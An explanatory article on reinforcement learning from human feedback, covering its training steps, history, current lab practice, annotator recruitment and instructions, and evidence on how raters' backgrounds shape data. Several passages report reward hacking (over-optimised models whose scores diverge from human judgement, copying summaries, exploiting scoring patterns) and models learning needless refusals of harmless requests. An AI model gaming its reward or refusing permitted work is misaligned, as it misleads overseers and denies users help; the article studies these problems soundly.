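# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what it achieves, needless refusals, annotator bias and cost

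## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators, whom a developer pays to write, compare or rate answers, read several answers to the same prompt and choose the better ones. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a score. The language model then answers new prompts, and training shifts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but followed instructions unreliably, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in three steps that most later accounts repeat.

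### Why a base model does not reliably follow instructions

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its developer feeds it a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training rewards it for giving high probability to the token that actually comes next. This task treats a request like any other text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training methods, describes a base model as continuing the user's words rather than answering them. For example, Ouyang and colleagues give a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career as a typical prompt from their customers. A base model may produce five ideas. It may also produce a forum reply from someone with the same complaint, or four more requests in the same style, because such a line often belongs to a list on a web page.

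The model usually has the knowledge it needs, and the difficulty is selecting from it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example that a model should have information about a misconception held by half of all people, but nobody wants it to assert that misconception in half of its answers. Training on prediction alone encourages this, because a model that matches its data repeats errors about as often as people make them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also point out that the prediction objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. A larger model predicts better but won't necessarily do what the user asks.

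### Supervised fine-tuning

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers written by people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write these answers for GPT-3. The dataset held about 13,000 training prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, either because they had learned that it handled them badly or because they had no reason to try, so the contractors had to write the earliest prompts.

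The mathematics of training does not change at this step. The model still predicts the next token, but now the text is a request followed by a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that prediction accuracy and human approval are only loosely related. After a single pass through the demonstrations, the model's predictions on held-out examples began to get worse, yet further passes, up to 16, kept improving both the reward model's scores and the annotators' ratings.

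Training a model by imitation is limited because someone must write every example, the model learns from weak examples as well as strong ones, and it gets no information about which of its own answers are better.

### The reward model

Annotators supply that information by comparing answers. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says comparisons work mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons also work better than absolute scores, which people struggled to give consistently in early trials reported by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Even when both answers are wrong, annotators can usefully choose the less bad one.

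For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. OpenAI then took a supervised fine-tuned model, removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the remainder to output a single number. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the language model had 175 billion; the smaller size saved computation, and training at the larger size could be unstable. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

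$$L(\theta) = -\operatorname{mean}_D\, \ln \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winner, the answer that the annotator preferred, and $y_l$ is the loser, the one the annotator rejected. $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\operatorname{mean}_D$ averages over it, first within each ranking and then across rankings, so that a long ranking does not outweigh a short one. The reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the model gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $\Delta$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

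The term inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that an annotator will prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that the annotator will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If the annotator chose A, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If the annotator chose B, it adds 1.31, and training changes the two rewards by a larger amount. This is the Bradley–Terry model. It is closely related to the Elo rating in chess, in which the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

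The prediction of which response an annotator will prefer depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would therefore leave every prediction unchanged, and a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards until the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Reward models predict annotators' choices only roughly. In a test with five groups of annotators, they correctly predicted about 72% of the choices of annotators whose comparisons they had trained on, and about 70% of the choices of a group left out of training. Annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models could hardly have done much better. The next step therefore optimizes for a noisy score.

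### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last step no annotator takes part. The language model receives one of about 31,000 customer prompts and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model. PPO makes the tokens of an answer more probable if the answer scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse, and it keeps each adjustment small. Then comes the next prompt. What the whole process tries to make as large as possible is

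$$J(\phi) = \operatorname{mean}_{x,y}\big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\, k(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \operatorname{mean}_{t}\big[\ln \pi_\phi(t)\big], \qquad k(x,y) = \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the language model being trained, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. The model $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model from which training started. The first average is over prompts and the answers $\pi_\phi$ generates for them. The reward model $r_\theta$ is now also frozen.

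The term $\beta\, k(x,y)$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the trained model moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The term weighted by $\gamma$ mixes in some of the original training in text prediction, where $t$ is a piece of ordinary text from the base model's training data. OpenAI added this term because RLHF had made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the plain form of RLHF.

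Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta$ is 0.2 and training has made answer A, which has a reward of 2, twenty times as probable as it was under the starting model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and A is now worth 1.4. Answer B, whose probability has not changed, keeps its full reward of 1, so training continues to favour A. When A is about 148 times as probable as at the start, the penalty reaches 1, the two answers are worth the same, and training stops favouring A. In a 100-token answer, raising the probability of each token by about 5% is enough to produce that 148-fold increase. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise the factor from 148 to about 22,000.

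The penalty for departing from the original model is needed because the reward measures what people want only for answers like the ones annotators compared. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising models against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked annotators to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while annotators' actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to their judgements. The penalty keeps the language model's answers similar to those for which the scores are still informative. It also stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ziegler and colleagues, whose annotators judged only style, relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

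Another remedy, which Ouyang and colleagues note, is to have annotators compare the improved model's answers, then fit a new reward model and train again. However, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models.

### Where the method came from

The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which showed the better behaviour. With 700 comparisons, the programs came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a formula, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, a program playing Pong sometimes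 learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, using a version of GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change its writing style, but training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries produced models that copied whole sentences from the article. The researchers called these models "smart copiers"; perhaps annotators in a hurry had treated copying as a sign of accuracy. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, nearly 65,000 comparisons and much closer contact with their annotators. Annotators preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. InstructGPT later applied the same method to nearly any customer request.

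### How laboratories use it in 2026

RLHF is now one stage among several. In *What Broke & Why*, the usual sequence is pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer or whether code passes its tests. For open-ended work, where no such check exists, developers also write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model grades an answer against each criterion and a formula combines the grades into one reward. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace an annotator's.

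Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, but replaces an answer's reward with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. This builds the KL penalty into the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler code and more stable training.

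Recent technical reports describe using human preferences at different points in training. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained its model in 21 environments, most with checkable rewards, then ran RLHF as a separate stage to improve the quality of interaction. The reward model was Alibaba's large language model Qwen3, which NVIDIA trained further on human comparisons, some public and some new. Six months later, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA mixed the two kinds of training, scoring each answer with either a checking program or a reward model. It then trained a separate copy of the model mainly by RLHF, using newly collected preference data. It taught the final model to match that copy's token probabilities on conversational prompts, and to learn in the same way from other copies specialized in reasoning, software and images.

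Training stages can interfere with one another. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that running RLHF on answers both with and without written reasoning weakened instruction-following so much that the researchers could not fully recover the gains from earlier training on checkable tasks. They therefore used RLHF only on answers with reasoning.

*GLM-5* (2026), a paper on a leading Chinese open model, explains why its developers combine several sources of reward. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output only a score are efficient and consistent, but a language model in training can more easily exploit superficial patterns in their scoring. Reward models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit but score less consistently. The developers also used answers by human experts as examples of style, because they had seen that training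 on machine-written text alone gradually makes a model's prose verbose and formulaic.

Some reinforcement learning work now omits the KL penalty. The GLM-5 team removed it when training on reasoning tasks to speed up improvement, and the experiments in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also omitted it. This is easier to justify when a program checks the result, because a correct sum is correct however far the model has moved from its starting point. When a learned reward model scores the result, the failure that Stiennon and colleagues found is still a reason to limit that movement somewhat.

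The term "RLHF" is now used more loosely. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, it means reinforcement learning against a ready-made reward model that the developers downloaded, without collecting any new human judgements. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Readers can therefore learn very little about a model's use of human feedback from the statement that it "was trained with RLHF".

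Anyone who runs or evaluates such a project needs to know who judged the model's outputs, what the project cost, what the annotators' working conditions were, how much the model improved, and how often it refuses needlessly. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to human values at large. Ziegler and colleagues warn that if the annotators who supplied the comparisons also grade the finished model, a good result shows that training fitted their judgements, but does not show whether those judgements captured what the developer cared about. Where annotators prefer a refusal to a risky answer, a model can earn reward by refusing, including when a request only looks risky. A fall in harmful answers is therefore hard to interpret until someone has counted the harmless requests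 that the model now declines.

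## Choosing and instructing the annotators

A developer collecting human feedback must decide how many annotators to hire, how to select them, what to tell them to reward and how to check their work. In 2022, two companies documented nearly opposite approaches. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic, training a forerunner of its Claude models, let a more loosely organized group of online workers decide largely for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers have published much less about their annotators since, so these two are still the best-documented cases.

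### What the annotators are for

Which approach is better depends on why the developer is consulting annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three justifications for doing so: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The annotators should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with a judgement can overrule it. Under evidence, annotators know something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medication is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. A designer who ignores these judgements loses information. Under authority, annotators settle a question because they are a random or representative sample of the public, acting as a small legislature. Their decision gives the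 designers a reason to change the model even if the designers think the decision is mistaken.

Authority is the hardest of these to establish. The designers hire the annotators, write the questions and decide how to combine the answers, so it is fair to ask how independent the annotators can be. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies that then operate independently of them. That seems right in principle, but a developer would have to commit beforehand to accepting the result. Ouyang and colleagues claimed no such authority for their annotators.

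Coyne classes OpenAI's project mainly as extension and Anthropic's as evidence. He thinks some combinations are incoherent, such as selecting annotators because they agree with the developer's staff and then presenting their choices as the public's. He advises developers to decide question by question. The designers can set the model's tone according to their own taste, people with relevant knowledge can judge facts, a sample of the community can judge offensiveness, and a representative body can decide whether the model should take sides in a political dispute. A developer that follows this advice must run several annotation projects instead of one, and somebody still has to decide how much each should count when they conflict.

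### How many annotators

OpenAI kept its team small because researchers can talk often and in detail with 40 people who do the work full-time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that such a group can't represent everyone who will use the model or be affected by it.

At the other extreme, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. A pool like this suits a developer who wants to learn what different populations prefer, but it works badly for extension because nobody can discuss borderline cases with thousands of people who each do a few hours' work.

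A few annotators can supply most of the data even when many are invited. Anthropic invited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, who held the platform's "Masters" qualification, and roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. Capping how much each person can submit prevents this. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studied whether AI assistants leak sensitive information, limited each annotator to one batch of six samples.

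The number of annotators who judge each comparison also matters. OpenAI usually paid for one judgement per comparison to save money. Suppose, for illustration, that every pair has one truly better answer and that each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so OpenAI's agreement rate of about 73% would imply a $p$ of about 0.84. A majority vote among three such annotators would be right about 93% of the time, at three times the price.

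This arithmetic assumes that disagreement is error. If annotators disagree because they want different things, a majority vote discards the minority's view, and it is better for the developer to keep the whole distribution of answers. Ouyang and colleagues note that repeated judgements would at least have shown where their annotators disagreed, and that a developer might want to give more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people independently chose the better of two actions in each scenario, partly so that the published data would preserve real uncertainty.

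### How to select them

OpenAI tested its candidates in four ways:

- They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and researchers compared their flags with their own.
- They ranked several answers to customers' prompts, and researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7.
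- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but it treated these as soft thresholds and made the final choice by judgement. The question about cultural groups was a substitute for selecting by background, which the company said it could not legally do when hiring contractors.

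Coyne seems too harsh in regarding the tests of sensitivity as a minor inconsistency. His reason is that they were used to find knowledge the designers lack, in a project otherwise built on the designers' views. But the flagging test measured agreement with the researchers, which is the plainest form of extension. The question about cultural groups fits too, because Coyne allows that designers may want annotators to track a community's standards on their behalf, and OpenAI wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

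Anthropic's researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They read samples of the most prolific workers' conversations and kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. This was quick and didn't penalise anyone for disagreeing with the staff, but it relied on the researchers' guess being right. The company hired more workers through Upwork, a freelancing site, after similarly light vetting. It had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers and found the quality considerably lower, though only from spot-checks.

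In 2023, Meta described a third approach for Llama 2, which was to test the people who wrote example answers. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training, the tests covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and included questions on sensitive topics and exercises in grading and writing answers. It is unclear whether Meta gave the same tests to the people who compared answers.

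Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set demographic targets when recruiting, but both surveyed their workers anonymously. Anthropic reported separately on its general workers and its "select" workers, about 30 people who regularly received priority tasks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, select | Anthropic, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
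| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian | 53% Southeast Asian, 5% East Asian | 11% | 3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

Fewer than half of OpenAI's contractors answered its survey, so each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Chalkidis gives the 53% as the share based in Southeast Asia, but the survey question was about ethnicity, and some of the Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian". Anthropic had its general workers mainly provoke harmful answers, so this older and whiter group may have had more influence over what counted as harm than over what counted as help. Experiments are needed to show whether differences like these change the judgements.

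The data also reflects the preferences of people other than the annotators. Customers wrote most of the prompts for which OpenAI's contractors compared answers. For most of the project, the company admitted these customers from a waitlist, and the first people on it were OpenAI employees.

### What to tell them to reward

While collecting training data, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

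Detailed instructions make judgements more consistent and show outsiders what the developer asked for, but they also carry over the designers' oversights. OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the project, so annotators made the early and late comparisons under slightly different rules. At one point it asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful", which required them to speculate about how someone would use the text. It replaced that question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

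Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as cost-effective as a smaller dataset that it had checked more intensively. It gave workers a good deal of guidance, although Bai and colleagues write that they mostly let workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful, warned them about invented websites and statistics, and gave them worked examples with verdicts. In one example, it criticized an answer that quoted an exact air fare from Dallas to Atlanta, because the model had no way of knowing the price. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with the select workers on Slack, a messaging service. The two companies therefore differed less in how much they told annotators than the usual contrast suggests.

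Coyne objects that both kinds of instruction leave open whose standard annotators should apply. An annotator judging whether an answer is "harmless" may apply company policy, a personal standard or the community's standard, and the resulting data will mix all of them. Better wording can settle this. "Which best fits company policy?" calls for extension, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" calls for evidence of what others think, and a question about whether the system should be able to produce the text calls for a decision. The instructions in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* clearly told annotators to follow their own opinion and not an external rubric. Coyne suspects that vague wording partly explains why annotators so often disagree. This is plausible, but he doesn't test it, and both he and Ouyang and colleagues call for experiments on how instructions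 affect the data.

Instructions to annotators can affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty). When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the annotators came to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference from them. They didn't test this against a second group of annotators working without that instruction. InstructGPT also did what users asked in most cases, even when the result could cause harm, which is consistent with the decision to put helpfulness first.

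An instruction doesn't help if annotators can't or won't follow it. Anthropic warned its workers about invented websites, but they often preferred answers with links that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. The design of the task can also cause problems. In the conversations meant to provoke harm, Anthropic asked workers to pick the *more* harmful of two answers so that they could push the model as far as possible. The researchers came to believe this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers choose the better answer.

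### How to check their work

Researchers usually check annotators by carefully judging a small set of "gold" items themselves, mixing these in with the ordinary items, and measuring how often each annotator gives the same answer. They also compare annotators with one another. The right checks depend on why annotators are being asked. Gold answers written by the designers make sense when annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment. Agreement among annotators makes sense in that case and when there is a fact to find, since people who track the same thing should converge. If annotators are there to represent a divided public, neither check is appropriate, and removing the dissenters would defeat the purpose.

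OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same suppliers, without any screening, to test the finished models. These annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened ones, so screening didn't produce visibly higher agreement. OpenAI had screened for agreement with its researchers and for sensitivity to the concerns of different groups, and such people may well differ among themselves. The screened and unscreened annotators may also have judged items of different difficulty.

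At Anthropic, annotators and researchers agreed about 63% of the time on some 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's results, but OpenAI's 73% measures agreement among annotators, not between annotators and researchers. The tasks also differed, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unrepresentative. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, so 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and 63% is about a quarter of the way.

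Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target either. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. This is a problem if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, because they can't reproduce it on questions where the designers disagree.

Anthropic tried stricter checks by having workers review one another's conversations, but found that agreement between a conversation's author and its reviewer was a poor guide to quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between the model's answers became harder, so people who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores. Frequent updates to the model also kept changing the difficulty of the task. The researchers then tried rating people by their performance as reviewers, but these ratings poorly matched the researchers' own spot-checks. A developer that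 dismisses annotators for low agreement may therefore lose the ones who ask the most demanding questions.

Some checks can catch annotators' carelessness without dictating their judgements. The *PrivacyAlign* interface warned annotators when they contradicted themselves, for example by preferring the only answer they had marked as leaking sensitive information, or when they tried to save an item after less than 90 seconds. They could override these warnings, but not the rules on how much detail to give. The interface also showed an AI-written comparison of the two answers, but only after annotators had recorded their own labels, choice and explanation, so that it wouldn't sway their first judgement.

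### What developers disclose

Chalkidis examined the public documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. Developers had published detailed information about how they collected human feedback for only the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and nearly all of it dated from 2022 and 2023.

Chalkidis found nothing further from OpenAI about hiring, screening or demographics after the InstructGPT paper. Anthropic's May 2025 document for Claude 4, much like the one for Claude 3, states that outside platforms engage and manage people who choose between answers, rate them and try to provoke unsafe ones. Meta's description of Llama 4 mentions a mix of human-written data from vendors and machine-written data. Google's first Gemini report says that the company considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain"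 data projects, but not whether these included comparisons. For Qwen, Chalkidis found no information on hiring or training annotators. The 2025 documents leave out how many people took part, where they lived, how they were tested, what they were told to reward and how often they agreed.

Commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Chalkidis also points to developers' growing interest in reasoning and tool use, and to their greater reliance on AI feedback, which leaves less human work to describe. In 2026, open models still had the gap in documentation that Lambert describes.

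Academic papers disclose more, but unevenly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how researchers recruited annotators for 90% of tasks, but released the instructions for only 34%, gave the annotators' language proficiency for 24% and described any training for 19%. Researchers may have considered these matters without reporting them, but readers can't check. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models reported less than papers that used them to build datasets, even though a paper's main claim often depends on such an evaluation. Reporting was already improving before 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist with questions for authors about annotation. The study found no substantial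 jump at that point and slower improvement afterwards.

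## Testing whether annotators' backgrounds change the data

The surveys of OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators show who judged the answers, but not whether other people would have produced a different model. That question involves three separate claims: that groups of people judge the same answers differently, that a reward model trained on their judgements inherits the difference, and that the finished language model behaves differently as a result. A difference in people's ratings can fail to reach the reward model. For example, if one group scores every answer half a point higher than another group does, but both rank the answers in the same order, their comparisons are identical, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons will not reflect the difference in scores. Most of the research concerns ratings, so the first claim has far more evidence than the other two.

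### Differences between groups of raters

Much of the early work dealt with offensive posts on social media. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk and asked them how offensive and how racist they found posts. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but no prejudice. Participants also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for unrestricted speech and attachment to tradition.

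Beliefs predicted the ratings much better than race did. Raters who scored higher for racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less racist (correlation −0.57), and this score accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. More conservative raters also found these posts less racist (correlation −0.44). Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. Raters who scored higher for racist beliefs were more likely to see racism in the posts in African American English, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts.

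Fifteen posts are a narrow basis for conclusions about language, so Sap and colleagues had another 173 people rate 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Participants who scored high for racist beliefs again gave the prejudiced posts lower ratings, and conservatives found the posts in African American English both more offensive and more racist.

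In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety judgements of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the more controlled of their two samples, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the judgement counted as "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 people for careless work, each conversation had 104 judgements, compared with three to five in most projects. About 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The other sample had 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India.

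Ethnic groups differed in how much their own members agreed, with Latino raters agreeing most by one measure and white raters by two others. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic characteristics influence perceptions of safety more than others. The gap between the raters and the company's safety specialists was more striking. The raters' majority label differed from the specialist's label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations the specialist saw something unsafe where the majority did not, and in 4% the reverse happened. Whether a developer hires specialists or members of the public may therefore matter as much as their ages or ethnicities.

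In a more recent study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers directly. Each person read five answers from a pool of 1,761, all to prompts about gender, and rated them for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were likely to be objectionable. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

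These percentages come from a regression that normally estimates odds, so they are probably best read as changes in odds. If 60% of women would call an answer toxic, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Reducing 1.5 by 18% gives 1.23, which means about 55% of men would call it toxic. Two women chosen at random would then agree about the answer 52% of the time, and a woman and a man 51% of the time. The average difference between the sexes can be real and still barely help predict what a particular person will say.

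RLHF uses comparisons, and the main public dataset of them from before 2025 is PRISM (2024), which collected judgements from 1,500 people in many countries. It contains 27,172 comparisons, about 1% of them in languages other than English, and records who made each one. But according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, only one person judged each prompt. If two groups in such a dataset seem to want different things, they may just have talked to the models about different subjects.

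Community Alignment, the newer dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism*, avoids this problem for part of its data. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and 66% of its 233,319 comparisons are in languages other than English. The same researchers also surveyed a representative sample of 15,000 people from the dataset's five countries. Participants saw everyday requests, each with four possible answers. These included answers written to express opposite values, either secular versus traditional or self-expression versus security. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle of both scales, but a substantial number fell clearly on each side. Developers can therefore infer rather little from someone's country about which answer that person wants.

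### What a reward model can learn from the difference

The evidence about reward models is thinner and mostly indirect. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores how toxic a text is. Like a reward model, it learns from people's labels. On prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On posts in African American English, its scores correlated more strongly with women's ratings than with men's, and this difference was clear. Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study, and it shows whose ratings the system's scores resemble. It doesn't show who labelled the training data, and testing one fixed system can't show how different labellers would have changed its scores.

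Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of a group left out of training nearly as well as those of the groups included. This is weak evidence against the idea that reward models inherit annotators' biases, because all the groups came from one small team that had passed the same screening. A fairer test would train one reward model on liberals' comparisons and another on the same number of conservatives' comparisons for the same prompts, then have both score answers that were in neither training set.

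Such a test would also need answers that differ on the points where annotators might disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, the annotators' choices can't show which of them would have preferred a religious one. The researchers found that such gaps are common. They sampled sets of four English answers to everyday prompts from 21 models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values.

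They then measured the effect on training. A language model stood in for an annotator who always favours one particular value, and labelled comparisons from PRISM accordingly. Llama models (Meta's open models) fine-tuned on these labels expressed that value better than the original models only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. The researchers then asked a single model for four responses that "represent diverse values" and used those as the candidate answers instead. The win rate rose to between 70% and 90%. Because a model supplied the labels, the experiment shows what training can pick up under ideal conditions, with a perfectly consistent annotator. The results also suggest that a study can find no difference between groups merely because the answers it showed them did not differ in any way they cared about.

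### Effects on the finished model

One way to look for an effect of annotators' backgrounds is to give a finished model an opinion survey. Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. According to Aroyo and colleagues, Santurkar's team used questions from US national surveys and measured how closely models' answers matched those of different demographic groups. This method can show whose opinions a model resembles, but not that annotators are the reason, because the base model's training data and the developer's rules also influence the answers.

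A model's survey answers may also be a poor guide to how it treats users. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, all 25 models tested rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale. But in dilemmas on which people disagreed, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

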